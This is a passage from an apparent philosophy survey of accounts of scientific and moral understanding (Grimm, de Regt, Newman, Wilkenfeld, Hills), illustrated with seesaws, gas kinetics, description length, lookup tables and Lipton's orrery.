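The seesaw also has a possibility space. A plank with 30 kg at 2 m and 40 kg at 1.5 m might be level because the products of mass and distance match, or because the pivot has rusted solid. If it has rusted, the plank will stay level even when the second child moves to 1 m. A person who has thought of both possibilities knows what to try next. Le Bihan is mainly interested in this kind of progress, because she wants to explain how models that scientists know to be inaccurate can be useful. But knowing several ways in which a seesaw might stay level doesn't amount to understanding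 why this one does. Collin Rice's account in *Understanding Realism* (2021) is closer to the actual phenomenon: scientific understanding comes from grasping a set of true modal information about it. This account specifies what kind of information a person must grasp but doesn't explain what grasping is.

### Learning the answers from someone else

Suppose the boy's parent tells him that the house would still be standing if the wires had been sound. He believes this and can now answer one what-if question. If answering is enough, he has some grasp of why the house burned down, although he has only accepted another sentence. Grimm's calculator example suggests that Grimm should say the boy has grasped nothing. But Grimm says the cook understands why her eyes are watering, and she might seem to know little more than that they wouldn't be watering if she weren't chopping onions.

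The cook can say, without being told, what would happen if she moved the chopping board outside or asked someone else to do the chopping, but the boy can answer only the question that his parent answered for him. If his parent kept supplying answers, the boy would become like the person who memorised a hundred balanced pairs.

With a complete list, that person would answer every question about the seesaw correctly, but like Block's machine, she would look up each answer separately instead of working it out from how one thing depends on another. Defenders of the modal account who think she grasps nothing have to add a condition about how a person reaches the answers.

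A pupil can gain some grasp of why the seesaw balances through testimony. If a teacher tells her that the products of weight and distance must match, and she accepts this on trust, she can work out arrangements that neither of them has ever considered. But she grasps less than someone who knows why the products matter. When the plank tilts slightly and the child at 2 m sinks by 2 cm, the child at 1.5 m rises by 1.5 cm. The lighter child moves further in exactly the proportion that makes up for her lower weight, since 30 × 2 = 40 × 1.5. Someone who knows this can also say how far you must pull the rope of a pulley to lift a load, because the same trade-off between weight and distance applies.

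### How many answers are enough

Ylikoski measures understanding by the number and variety of questions a person can answer. The number alone is not much use. The pupil with the equation can answer infinitely many questions, about children of 30 kg, 30.1 kg and so on, but they are all the same question with different figures. Variety is a better measure, though it is hard to say when two questions differ in kind.

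Grimm doesn't set a minimum for understanding, as his comparison of the cook with the chemist suggests. His view implies that someone who can correctly anticipate a single change understands a little.

More answers may not always mean more understanding. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, notes that early versions of Woodward's theory seemed unable to show that explanations in biology or psychology are ever better than detailed physical ones. Grasping raises a similar difficulty. Someone who could calculate the motion of every particle in the seesaw and the children could answer every what-if question that the pupil with the equation can, and many more. But she might never notice that only two masses and two distances matter to the balance. If the pupil understands something that she doesn't, the number of what-if questions each can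 answer doesn't explain the difference.

### Whether seeing is more than the ability

Grimm often writes that a person who understands "sees" how things depend on each other. In the 2011 chapter, seeing this seems to mean being able to anticipate changes. In 2014, he wrote that someone who sees how things are related will "characteristically" be able to answer what-if questions, which allows for the seeing and the ability to be different things.

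Zagzebski took seeing more literally, holding that understanding is a conscious state open to the person who has it, so nobody can understand without understanding that they understand. Grimm replied in his 2006 paper with the example of a broken refrigerator. You find it warm and unplugged, and you take yourself to see why it stopped working. In fact a short circuit broke it, and somebody unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. Your experience could be the same as if you had been right. As with the "aha!", the example leaves open whether anyone could understand without such an experience.

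If seeing is just the ability to anticipate changes, then grasp is an inferential ability, and a thinker who reliably made the right inferences about interventions would have everything that grasp requires. Hu later defended an account of grasping based on counterfactual reasoning, and researchers have asked language models counterfactual questions. If seeing is something more, Grimm needs to explain what it is. He compares it to the rational insight that lets us see that 207 and 86 must make 293, but philosophers disagree about whether we have such insight, and he says that his view of causes doesn't depend on the comparison. Without the comparison, the only difference he describes between a person who sees why the house burned down and one who merely assents is in what each can anticipate.

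## Intelligible theories and manipulable representations, 2005 to 2019

Grimm left it unclear whether someone who sees how things depend on each other has anything more than the ability to anticipate changes. Other philosophers tried to describe what underlies that ability. Henk de Regt thought it was skill in using a theory, and Mark Newman thought it was a mental model that a person builds by making the right inferences. Daniel Wilkenfeld first proposed a mental representation that a person can usefully modify, and later a compact store of information from which a person can rebuild much more information.

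### Intelligible theories

In an example from 2009, De Regt describes a student who has memorised Bernoulli's principle, that a fluid's pressure is lower where the fluid moves faster. The student also knows all the background facts about the plane and the air, but can't use any of this to explain why jets fly. Newman (2013) discusses the example at length in *EMU and inference*. De Regt thinks the student lacks the skill of constructing an explanation from what he knows. This is a better diagnosis than a lack of facts, because more facts wouldn't help the student, just as they wouldn't help Strevens's character who knows Newton's laws but can't see how Kepler's follow.

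Whether people can exercise this skill also depends on the theory, because some theories are easier to use than others. De Regt and Dieks based a general account on this in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003, published in a journal in 2005), and De Regt developed the account in a 2017 book. He defines *intelligibility* as the value that scientists attribute to the qualities of a theory that make it easier to use, where using a theory means building explanatory models with it. According to Lawler's *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, the main qualities De Regt has in mind are that people can visualise what the theory describes, that it appeals to causes and that it unifies different phenomena.

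That definition is abstract, so de Regt adds a more concrete criterion. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation. A qualitative consequence might be that the pressure will rise, rather than by how much.

Intelligibility then becomes one of the conditions for understanding a phenomenon. According to de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that

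1. rests on an intelligible theory,
2. is empirically adequate, which means roughly that it fits the observations, and
3. is internally consistent.

The list doesn't include truth. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, says explicitly that intelligibility is the crucial condition and that it lets scientists understand things through idealised or even fictional models. Khalifa, reviewing the book, worried that just-so stories could meet these conditions too.

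### Boltzmann's gas

De Regt and Dieks take their main illustration from the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who began his lectures on gas theory with a picture before introducing the equations. In this picture, a gas is a vast number of tiny molecules flying about freely, heat is their motion, and pressure is the effect of their hitting the walls of the container. Heating the gas in a sealed container makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure must rise. Squeezing the gas into a smaller container gives the molecules less distance to travel between walls, so they hit them more often and the pressure also rises.

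Anyone who follows this has worked out the rough content of two gas laws without solving an equation, so the theory is intelligible to them by de Regt's criterion.

The exact calculation takes a little longer. As *Thermodynamics of dilute gases* explains, a molecule of mass m that strikes a wall with speed vₓ towards it, and bounces straight back, transfers momentum of 2mvₓ to the wall. In a cube with sides of length L, the molecule has to cross the box and return before it hits the same wall again, which takes a time of 2L/vₓ. Dividing the momentum by the time gives an average force of mvₓ²/L, and dividing this by the area of the wall, L², gives a pressure of mvₓ²/L³. If there are N molecules moving in all directions in a volume V, the total is

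P = Nm⟨v²⟩ / 3V,

where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds. The speed comes in twice, because faster molecules hit both more often and harder. If every molecule moved twice as fast, there would be twice as many hits and each would be twice as hard, so the pressure would be four times as high. This takes a fourfold rise in absolute temperature.

Someone who knows only the picture could predict that the pressure will rise when the gas is heated, but not by how much. Putting numbers into the equation gives the size of the rise, but a person who does only that could have no idea why the speed is squared. I think the person who knows the picture has the better claim to understand why the pressure rises.

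It helps that person to have learned what heat and pressure are. *Understanding Physics* (2021) criticizes de Regt's theory, like Grimm's, for leaving out "what" questions. Boltzmann's example partly supports this criticism, because nobody could reason from heating to faster molecules without first accepting that heat is the molecules' motion.

Qualitative reasoning also can't answer some fairly simple questions about gases. Suppose you replace the hydrogen in a container with the same number of oxygen molecules at the same temperature. An oxygen molecule is 16 times as heavy, which should make it hit the wall harder, but heavier molecules move more slowly at a given temperature, which should make the hits weaker and less frequent. You need a calculation to find out which effect is larger. Oxygen molecules move a quarter as fast, so they hit the wall a quarter as often, and each hit is 16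 × ¼ = 4 times as hard. The effects cancel exactly, so the pressure stays the same. A person who can do this calculation understands something about gases that can't be worked out from the qualitative picture alone.

### Skills and context

The physicist Lord Kelvin said that the test of understanding a subject in physics is whether we can make a mechanical model of it. Many nineteenth-century physicists agreed with him. Quantum theory then made it impossible to model everything mechanically, and de Regt, in *Kelvin's dictum revived*, concludes that Kelvin had mistaken one useful way to understand for the only one. Biologists still use mechanical models because they let people see how a system produces its behaviour.

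Whether a theory is intelligible depends on who is using it. Physicists who have spent years with diagrams may see at once what a diagram implies, while colleagues with different training may need the algebra. Many of Newton's contemporaries found the idea that the sun pulls on the earth across empty space unintelligible, but later physicists learned to reason with it and no longer objected to it. Physicists' skills had changed, along with the qualities they valued in a theory, but the theory had not become any more visualisable or mechanical.

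This makes intelligibility relative but not a matter of opinion, since a physicist can feel fully comfortable with a theory and still get its consequences wrong.

De Regt's account is harder to apply to grasping than it looks, because he is mainly interested in scientific communities. His conditions require that there be an explanation, but they don't mention anyone who has it. Fire investigators have an excellent explanation of how faulty wiring starts fires, but the boy whose house burned down still doesn't understand why it did. Lawler argues more generally that understanding must involve someone who takes some attitude towards the explanation. She also objects that de Regt conflates what people need to acquire understanding with what understanding consists in.

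We could repair the criterion by applying it to one person at a time, so that the boy would have to recognise for himself what follows from the claim about the wiring. But Lawler thinks recognising a theory's consequences is a manifestation of its intelligibility, not a condition for it. If she is right, Boltzmann's reader can predict the rise in pressure *because* the theory is intelligible to him, and we still need to know what intelligibility is.

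Another problem is that someone can meet the criterion without knowing any causes. A person who knows only that storms follow a falling barometer can predict them without calculating, and Lawler notes that de Regt has to allow that citing a correlation can provide understanding. That may be tolerable in a theory of how scientists use theories, but it is much less plausible for understanding-why. Adding Woodward's interventions to the criterion would fix this, but an important part of the account would then depend on them.

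### Newman on following an explanation

Newman thinks de Regt demands too much. In *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, Newman (2012) imagines someone who knows Bernoulli's principle and the conditions around a wing, and can see how it follows that the plane stays up, but is very bad at producing his own derivations. Newman would say this person understands why the plane stays up. He offers himself as an example, since he knows what it means to add up the changes in momentum and energy in a region of the air flowing past a plane, but says he couldn't do the calculation.

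De Regt could reply that he asked only for the qualitative consequences, not the calculation. Newman considers this and answers that such knowledge is too slight to count as scientific understanding. For instance, he might "see" that lift increases linearly as a plane speeds up, but he calls this a popular-level relation with little explanatory importance. In fact, lift increases with the *square* of the speed if everything else stays the same, so doubling the speed gives four times the lift. It would be harsh to conclude from this mistake that Newman doesn't understand why planes stay up, because he still got the qualitative consequence right, and that is rather good evidence for de Regt's view.

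Newman's own account comes from psychologists' work on how people understand what they read. Suppose a story mentions a driver who throws a cigarette out of his car window, and the next sentence is about a forest fire. Readers infer that the cigarette started the fire, usually without noticing that they have inferred anything. Psychologists distinguish several levels at which a reader can represent a text:

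- The *surface code* is the wording.
- The *textbase* is the set of claims that the words express.
- The *situation model* is a mental representation of the situation itself, including what causes what.
- The *problem model* adds the formal knowledge needed to solve a particular problem, such as how fast a heavier plane would have to fly.

Someone who memorises an explanation may form only a textbase. Newman identifies understanding with having built a situation model, and he thinks de Regt is wrong to require a problem model as well.

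He cites an experiment in which Kate Cain and colleagues (2001) studied children who were poor at comprehension. These children had trouble making inferences that combined a text with background knowledge, whether they read a story or listened to it. Poor memory didn't explain this. The children often had the information they needed but failed to select it. This is good evidence that comprehending a story takes more than remembering it, but it leaves open whether the inferences make up the comprehension or only help to produce it.

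Newman also relies on the psychologist Walter Kintsch, who held that comprehension is largely automatic, whereas problem-solving is deliberate and demanding. This contrast is a weaker objection to de Regt than Newman supposes. A physicist who hears that a gas has been heated doesn't have to work out that its pressure will rise. Newman himself mentions chess masters, who see a good move at a glance where a beginner has to search for it. Recognising the qualitative consequences of a familiar theory seems closer to what Kintsch calls comprehension than to problem-solving.

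#### Inferring why the cause is a cause

For Newman, the inferences that matter are those that identify *why* a cause has its effect. To understand why a plane stays up, you have to infer which properties of moving air allow it to push on a wing, not just accept that air pressure holds the plane up. You must also have actually made these inferences, and made them correctly, because someone who merely could make them has only potential understanding.

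A rainbow forms when sunlight enters a raindrop, bends, reflects off the back and bends again on the way out. Different colours bend by different amounts, so the white light spreads into a spectrum. Because raindrops are round, the light they send back is most concentrated at an angle of about 42 degrees, and the drops that lie in that direction from an observer form an arc. A reader who follows each step knows why there are colours and why there is a bow. Newman points out that most readers still don't know why light bends when it enters water, so their understanding is shallower than a physicist's.

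Newman holds that understanding gets deeper with the number and importance of the inferences a person makes. Because he allows for shallow understanding, he avoids the difficulty that Grimm raised for Pritchard with the example of the cook and the chemist.

In the 2013 paper, Newman compares his four-year-old daughter with his students. She knows what all the words in a short explanation of flight mean, believes the explanation because she trusts him, and can repeat it. When he asks how a hang-glider or a helicopter stays up, she stares at him blankly. His students can't say what would happen if the wing were twice as big, but they see that a hang-glider works on the same principle as a plane. Newman credits the students, but not his daughter, with understanding.

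This seems right, but it fits awkwardly with his 2012 complaint that understanding an explanation should not require applying it to new situations. The students differ from the child precisely because they can apply the explanation to a hang-glider. If that ability is essential, Newman and de Regt disagree mainly about how difficult the new cases should be.

### Wilkenfeld's manipulable representations

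Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013) starts from the observations that understanding a thing seems related to being able to manipulate it, and that understanding is a mental state. The manipulation therefore need only be mental. For example, an astronomer who understands a comet can move it in her head even though she can't move it physically.

His definition, which is about understanding anything at all and not only why something happened, has four parts:

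1. The person has a mental representation of the thing.
2. She could modify this representation in small ways.
3. Having the modified representation would enable her to make useful inferences about the thing, or to manipulate it usefully.
4. The context in which someone credits her with understanding determines which modifications matter and what counts as useful.

An electrician who has heard why the house burned down represents a damaged wire that carries a current, grows hot and sets fire to the timber beside it. She can add a fuse to this representation and infer that the current would have stopped before the wire got hot enough. She can also move the wire away from the timber, or picture the same damage in the house next door. The boy has only a sentence about wiring. He could swap "wiring" for "plumbing", but this wouldn't enable him to infer anything useful.

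Wilkenfeld's account also deals well with Lipton's man with the orrery. The man presumably now has a mental model of the orrery that he can manipulate, and Wilkenfeld doesn't require the representation to be verbal.

Wilkenfeld illustrates the role of context by considering what it takes to understand why two people became friends. A psychology conference needs a speaker with a theory of friendship, but if we want help getting through a party, a mutual acquaintance with no theory may understand it better. Wilkenfeld uses practical effects to decide which representations count, and intends the account to cover people and works of art as well as events.

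David Bourget's *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* lists Wilkenfeld's account as one of only three serious attempts to explain grasping that he knew of, alongside proposals by Grimm and Martine Nida-Rümelin, and classifies all three as inferential theories. Wilkenfeld's account is close to Grimm's, which also involves a miniature model of a system that you can change in your mind to see what follows. Wilkenfeld makes having a representation part of his definition of understanding, whereas Ylikoski treated a mental model as only a likely cause of the right performance.

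Wilkenfeld later became dissatisfied with his definition. Someone who has memorized a proof could "correct" a mistake in it by reciting the whole proof again from the beginning, which modifies a representation usefully but shows no understanding of the proof. Wilkenfeld also claims that understanding doesn't require being able to modify the representation, because a meticulous logician might understand a proof and never make a mistake that needs correcting. This second objection is weaker, because the definition only concerns what the logician could do, and she could still correct a mistake if she made one.

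### Understanding as compression

In *Muddy understanding*, Wilkenfeld (2017) argued that we can assess understanding on two separate scales, one for how accurately a person represents something and one for what the person can do as a result. His next proposal, in *Understanding as Compression*, tried to connect the two. It starts with his logic students, who just after cramming for an exam might be able to recite more of the subject than he can, including a derivation of 20 or 30 lines that he has never memorised. He doesn't need to, because he remembers a few basic facts and rules and can recreate the derivation from them.

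He concludes that to understand something is to have a compact *kernel* of information about it and the ability to rebuild the rest. More exactly, one person understands a thing better than another does, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more of the relevant kind of information about it from a shorter accurate description. She must also have some idea of which information is relevant.

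To measure how short a description is, Wilkenfeld borrows the principle of *minimum description length* from statistics. The best description of some data is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of a hypothesis about the pattern in the data, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever you must add to recover the data exactly, given that hypothesis.

A sequence of 1,000 digits that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, except for three wrong digits, takes 1,000 bits to write out. A shorter description gives the rule "alternate, starting with 0", which might take 50 bits in a suitable code, and lists the positions of the three exceptions. Ten bits are enough to specify one position in 1,000, so the total is 50 + 3 × 10 = 80 bits. If the digits had come from coin tosses, about 500 of them would break the rule, and listing those exceptions would take around 5,000 bits, so it would be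 better to write out the sequence.

A complete list of which way the seesaw tips would need 741,321 entries, one for each arrangement of the children. The pupil who knows the equation has it as her kernel and can work out every entry by multiplying and comparing.

The modal account could not easily explain how this pupil could understand the balance better than someone who calculates the motion of every particle. On Wilkenfeld's view, she can understand it better because she gets all the relevant answers from a far shorter description and knows they are the relevant ones.

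Understanding can still depend on what somebody else says. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter knows why he was late home when he tells her that a meeting ran long. He allows that she understands this to some extent, but his wife, who has sat through meetings, can infer much more from the same remark. He follows Kelp's *Understanding Phenomena* (2015) in treating "better" and "worse" understanding as basic. On this view, saying that somebody simply understands means that they understand well enough for the purpose at hand.

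He gives a good reason to value compression apart from saving memory. Measurements usually contain some random error. A complicated curve that passes close to every point will fit the errors as well as the pattern, so it will predict new measurements badly. A simpler curve that misses most of the points slightly may do much better. People who have found a short description are therefore more likely to be right about cases they haven't seen.

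#### Short descriptions of the wrong kind

Not every short description gives understanding. Abbreviating a recurring string of symbols in a proof would help a computer store the file, but it wouldn't help you follow the argument. Wilkenfeld replies that he is describing understanding in people, and that people can't usually reconstruct a proof from patterns like that. He makes a similar point about the Sheffer stroke, a single logical symbol that can replace "and", "or" and "not". Systems that use only this symbol are very economical, but most people can only memorise proofs in them.

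That reply makes understanding depend on the peculiarities of human memory. If it is right, a creature with a different memory could count as understanding a proof through symbol patterns that are useless to us, and it isn't obvious that the creature would understand the *proof*.

The barometer example raises a more serious difficulty. "When the needle falls, expect a storm" is a very short description that generates a lot of accurate information about the weather, but someone who has only this rule doesn't understand why storms happen. Wilkenfeld concedes that only information about causes can answer a request for the causes of an event. He adds that if people asked "schwhy" something happened, meaning how it relates to apple carts, only information about apple carts would do. This makes his theory compatible with the example, but compression no longer explains the difference between understanding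 why and merely predicting. To explain that difference, he needs to say which information is about causes, and Woodward's theory is the natural place to look. Compression then explains why the pupil with the equation is better off than somebody with a long list of facts about interventions.

### Scientists who only calculate

De Regt offers his criterion only as a sufficient condition for intelligibility and allows that theories can be intelligible in other ways. So it doesn't strictly imply that a physicist fails to understand gases if she can never tell whether the pressure of a gas will rise until she has worked through the equations. Lawler objects that De Regt nonetheless calls the criterion a test. If some theories are intelligible without meeting it, failing the test doesn't show that a theory is unintelligible.

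Whether she understands depends on how she calculates. She might only put numbers into the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, where k is a constant and T the absolute temperature. She can then say that doubling the temperature doubles the pressure if the volume stays the same, so she knows how pressure depends on temperature. But the law doesn't describe what the molecules are doing, so she has no idea why the dependence holds. Newman's description of such a person as someone who can "plug and chug" seems fair.

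Or she might work through the derivation from colliding molecules each time, following every step. It would be strange to deny that she understands just because she needs a pencil. She goes through the same reasons as Boltzmann's reader, more slowly and in more detail. Her disadvantage is mainly practical. Most real gases are too complicated for exact solutions, so physicists have to decide what to ignore before they can calculate anything, and deciding well requires some idea of what will happen. Without that idea, she would also be slow to notice if a misplaced minus sign made the pressure of a heated gas fall in her calculation.

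Scientists don't lose their understanding by using a machine to do the arithmetic. Wilkenfeld notes that scientists who depend on computers usually know what kind of result to expect, know how to set up the calculation and remember what earlier calculations showed. We wouldn't say that a scientist stops understanding a phenomenon when her computer freezes. But on Wilkenfeld's view, somebody who knows only which button starts the program understands very little.

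### Calculators and lookup tables

A pocket calculator is an awkward case for the compression view. It uses a small set of rules to produce more correct sums than any table could hold. If understanding addition only meant generating a lot of accurate information from a short description, the calculator would understand it better than most people do.

Wilkenfeld avoids counting the calculator as understanding arithmetic by restricting his definition to persons, but that doesn't explain what the calculator lacks. His requirement that one know which information is relevant gives a better explanation. The calculator can't tell whether a problem calls for adding or multiplying, and it has no means of working out why carrying digits gives the right result. Newman could add that it has no model of any situation in which there are things to count. These are real deficiencies, but they are deficiencies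 in what the calculator can do. A machine that overcame them would have a much stronger claim to understand, and de Regt has since helped propose tests of such abilities in machines.

Block's table of conversations more directly challenges the idea that an internal representation distinguishes understanding from merely giving the right answers. The table contains thousands of sentences about faulty wiring. If storing a sentence counts as having a representation, the machine has plenty of representations, and requiring them in a definition of understanding doesn't rule it out.

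The *other* conditions exclude the machine. For Newman, it fails because it has never inferred anything. Wilkenfeld's first account requires that a small modification to a representation be useful, but changing the wiring details in one stored conversation leaves all the others unchanged. His second requires a compact kernel, which the machine lacks because it stores every answer separately. Block couldn't say exactly what a process richer than searching a list would need. A plausible suggestion is a short description that can generate the answers, where changing the description changes many of them.

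Searle's Chinese room is harder to exclude. Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step. Wilkenfeld compares him to a logician in the Chinese room, but the student is more like Block's machine, because he had stored the finished product. If Searle's man can answer questions that nobody wrote down in advance, his rulebook must generate answers, and it must be vastly shorter than a list of all the conversations it could support. If he memorised the rulebook, he would carry a compact kernel and a process for unpacking it, and Searle would still insist that he understands no Chinese.

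Wilkenfeld could reply that the man has no representation of hamburgers, only of squiggles. He would then need to explain what makes something in a person's head a representation of hamburgers or wiring, rather than merely a structure that reliably helps produce the right sentences about them. The definitions of manipulability and compression both presuppose an answer.

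## Grasp as a cluster of abilities to explain, infer and apply, 2009 to 2016

Newman and Wilkenfeld described mental representations, so they had to say what makes a representation about a particular thing, such as wiring or hamburgers. The moral philosopher Alison Hills could set that problem aside because she described only what a person who grasps a reason can do. On her *ability account*, to grasp why something is so is to be able to do things such as explain it, draw conclusions from the explanation and apply the explanation to new cases. She came to this view from ethics, where she was asking what is wrong with taking somebody's word for it that an action is immoral.

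### Eleanor and her friend

In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), Hills imagines a woman called Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Eleanor doesn't think about these further but asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. She believes it because she knows that her friend is normally trustworthy and reliable.

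If the friend is right, Eleanor plausibly knows that eating meat is wrong, but if somebody offers her a leather jacket or a plate of mussels, she will have to ask her friend again. The boy in the burned house was at least told what caused the fire, but Eleanor wasn't told why eating meat is wrong.

Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, calls testimony "pure" when it gives no indication of the reasons. Pure testimony is often perfectly good. If someone who knows about tax tells you how many millions a 1% rise in sales tax will bring in, you should believe her. But if she adds that the rise would be morally wrong, Hills thinks you should ask for her reasons and judge them yourself.

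Hills thinks the difference arises because you miss out on understanding when you defer to others about morality. She doesn't think people's unreliability explains it. She agrees that many people are unreliable about morality, but finds it implausible that everyone else is much less reliable than you. If your friend really is the better judge, trusting her seems responsible. Nor do you always have stronger evidence of your own, since some moral questions don't have obvious answers.

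Routley (2024), in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem*, summarises why Hills thought in 2009 that moral understanding matters. Hills held that it is the only way to do the right thing reliably, and that we need it to justify ourselves to others, to be virtuous and to perform *morally worthy* actions, which are right actions done for the reasons that make them right. The point about reliability is the weakest, because Eleanor could act well for years if her friend were always available to advise her. But if a butcher asks her what is wrong with his trade, she can say only that a friend told her it was wrong, and when she turns down a steak she isn't responding to anything about animals.

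### The six abilities

Hills gave the account its general form in "Understanding Why" (*Noûs*, 2016). A person can know that q is the reason why p without grasping the link between them. Someone who grasps the link has it under her control, much as someone holding a ball controls it and can turn it, throw it or pass it to somebody else. Grimm had also considered this comparison but preferred the one with levers.

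Suppose for the sake of the example that eating meat is wrong (p) because farming causes animals great suffering for a small pleasure (q). A similar claim, p′, is that wearing fur is wrong, and its reason, q′, is that fur farming causes animals great suffering for the sake of fashion. Hills lists six abilities, and Eleanor would need all of them:

1. **To follow someone else's explanation of why p.** When her friend describes a pig farm, Eleanor sees how this counts against eating pork, and doesn't just hear some facts about pigs.
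2. **To explain why p in her own words.** She can tell the butcher what is wrong with eating meat without reciting what her friend said.
3. **To conclude that p, or that probably p, from the information that q.** If she had learned about the suffering first, she could have worked out for herself that eating meat is wrong.
4. **To conclude that p′, or that probably p′, from the information that q′.** When she reads about fur farms, she concludes that wearing fur is wrong.
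5. **To give the right explanation, q, when told that p.** Of all the things that are true of meat, including its price and its effect on the heart, she picks out the suffering.
6. **To give the right explanation, q′, when told that p′.** If someone tells her only that wearing fur is wrong, she can say why.

The third and fifth abilities run in opposite directions, and a person can have one without the other. Someone who has watched a barometer for years can infer a storm from a falling needle, but if you ask her why there was a storm, she will give the wrong answer.

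The abilities that concern p and q alone are fairly easy to fake. Eleanor's friend could coach her to give the reason when she hears the verdict about meat, and vice versa. Coaching her about fur is much harder if neither of them has thought of it, so the account depends mostly on the fourth and sixth abilities.

The fourth ability covers many what-if questions, though they aren't on the list themselves. Hills's example in the 2015 chapter is understanding why giving money to charity is good, and her explanation is that it helps people in great need. Someone who grasps this can also draw conclusions about a charity that isn't very efficient. That is close to asking how the gift's goodness would change if the money did less, the kind of question a defender of the modal account would ask.

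### Why more facts would not be enough

Eleanor's friend gets tired of the phone calls and starts giving reasons. Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering it causes, but she might not see that fur raises the same issue. If her friend tells her about fur, she might still miss cosmetics tested on rabbits. A general principle would be more useful, such as that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit. But Eleanor would still have to judge for herself whether a better moisturiser is a small benefit and whether a rabbit's sore eyes are great suffering.

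According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hills concludes that a person could have all the extra knowledge and still lack the good judgement that produces new true beliefs about related matters. She regards the abilities as skills, which people learn by practice.

This is convincing for lists of facts but less so for principles, to a degree that depends on the subject. A pupil who knows the seesaw equation needs only to multiply to use it, and she could do that before she had heard of seesaws. It would be odd to say that her grasp of the seesaw consists in a new skill when she has gained only an equation. Emily Sullivan's *Understanding: not know-how* develops the related objection that the abilities that make up understanding-why are of the same kind as those in ordinary knowledge.

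Hills says that if moral understanding is propositional knowledge at all, it is practical knowledge of the kind that the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson describe. They hold that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to ride one. A spectator can know this fact from watching a cyclist and still fall off when she tries it herself, so Stanley and Williamson say that the cyclist knows it under a "practical mode of presentation". Hills concedes a good deal here, because Eleanor and her friend might then know exactly the same facts. But they would know them in different ways, and it is hard to describe the practical way without mentioning abilities again.

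### Degrees

The abilities come in degrees, so the account allows for people who understand a little. A child who says that eating pigs is wrong because it hurts them can probably extend this reasoning to cows and chickens, but not to mussels. Hills is sympathetic to the idea that context determines how much ability is enough to count as understanding, so a parent might say that the child understands while a philosophy examiner might say that she doesn't. Hills also admits that some cases may require abilities beyond these six.

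The abilities don't have to improve together. An experienced nurse may be very good at seeing what she owes a new patient but poor at explaining it, and the reverse may be true of a lecturer in medical ethics. The list of abilities doesn't determine which of them has the better grasp, and there may be no answer. This isn't much of an objection, since it seems to describe such people accurately. A person who completely lacks one of the abilities is a harder case, because Hills seems to make each of them necessary.

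### Lipton's orrery

Peter Lipton's man with the orrery is such a person. Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars from night to night, but about every two years it reverses and drifts westwards for some weeks. Astronomers call this *retrograde motion*. The man comes to understand why it happens by turning the handle of his model.

Earth moves faster than Mars and on a smaller orbit, so it regularly overtakes Mars on the inside. While it does, Mars appears to move backwards, as a slower car does when you pass it on a motorway. Earth covers about 360/365 = 0.986 degrees of its orbit each day and Mars about 360/687 = 0.524 degrees. Earth therefore gains 0.462 degrees a day and overtakes Mars every 360/0.462 days, which is about 780 days.

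The man fails the second of Hills's tests, since he can't explain retrograde motion in his own words. If he nonetheless understands it, as Lipton and Strevens think, then that ability is not necessary. (David Bourget also discusses the orrery, in defending the view that grasping is a conscious experience.)

He may do well on the other tests. If a friend says that Earth overtakes Mars on the inside, he will probably say that's what he meant. If someone asks about Jupiter, he can turn the handle and point. He may even notice that Jupiter hardly moves in a year, so Earth laps it more often (about every 400 days) than it laps Mars. He can show someone else why Mars turns back by moving the model slowly and holding a ruler from Earth through Mars to the wall behind. It seems pedantic to deny that this is an explanation just because he didn't speak.

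Suppose another man has played with the same orrery but can't say or show what Jupiter will do, and his friend's explanation about overtaking means nothing to him. If he insisted that he understood why Mars turns back, we would have no reason to believe him, however sure he felt. So the orrery is a good objection to the phrase "in her own words", but not to the idea that grasping is a matter of abilities, because Hills can allow people to explain things with their hands.

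Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, defends the importance of explanation differently, arguing that Lipton's examples are all compatible with treating explanation as the *ideal* of understanding. On this view, we should judge any other way of understanding by how well it replicates what a good and correct explanation would provide. The man would gain something from the calculation, because he couldn't learn from an orrery with roughly made gears that the interval is 780 days. But if he learned only to say "Earth overtakes Mars on the inside", he would gain very little understanding of the planets.

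### How similar is a similar case?

If beef counts as a similar case to pork, Eleanor can pass Hills's fourth test without any grasp, just as Strevens's student could pass exams about inclined planes. If the test includes the ethics of insect farming, most people who have thought carefully about meat will be unsure what to say. Newman's question about the hang-glider falls between these two cases.

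Whether the same reason applies is a better standard for comparing cases than how alike they look. The reason against eating pork doesn't apply to an animal that a car has already killed, because nobody farmed it, even though it is also meat. The reason does apply to a rabbit in a cosmetics laboratory, which looks nothing like a pork chop. A fair test would therefore include cases that look different but deserve the same answer, along with similar-looking cases that deserve different answers. Hills's inefficient charity is an example of the second kind, because it is still a charity but the reason for giving to it is weaker.

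Eleanor can't use this standard to prepare for the test, because she would have to grasp the reason before she could tell which cases share it. The definition still isn't circular, since whether two cases share a reason doesn't depend on what she grasps. How wide a range of cases the test should cover is still an open question, and the answer may also vary with context.

Moral cases are further complicated because several reasons usually apply at once. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) describes Anna, a journalist who is about to leave for a dangerous region. Her family will lose sleep worrying if she tells them where she is going, but she will have to lie to keep it from them. She thinks hard about both considerations and decides to lie, which Dishaw stipulates is the wrong decision.

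Anna can't understand why lying is right, because it isn't. Nor can she understand why telling the truth is right, because she doesn't believe that it is. Yet she has seen everything that matters and taken it seriously. Dishaw concludes that some moral understanding consists in understanding how a consideration bears on what to do, rather than in understanding-why.

Hills can accept this and still learn something about her own tests. If we mark people only on their verdicts, Anna scores the same as someone who tossed a coin and lost. But people with an ability can still make mistakes, as when a good pianist plays a wrong note. Over a long run of cases, Anna would probably do much better than the coin. We learn little from her verdict in any single case, and more by asking people what they took into account.

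### Using an explanation to act

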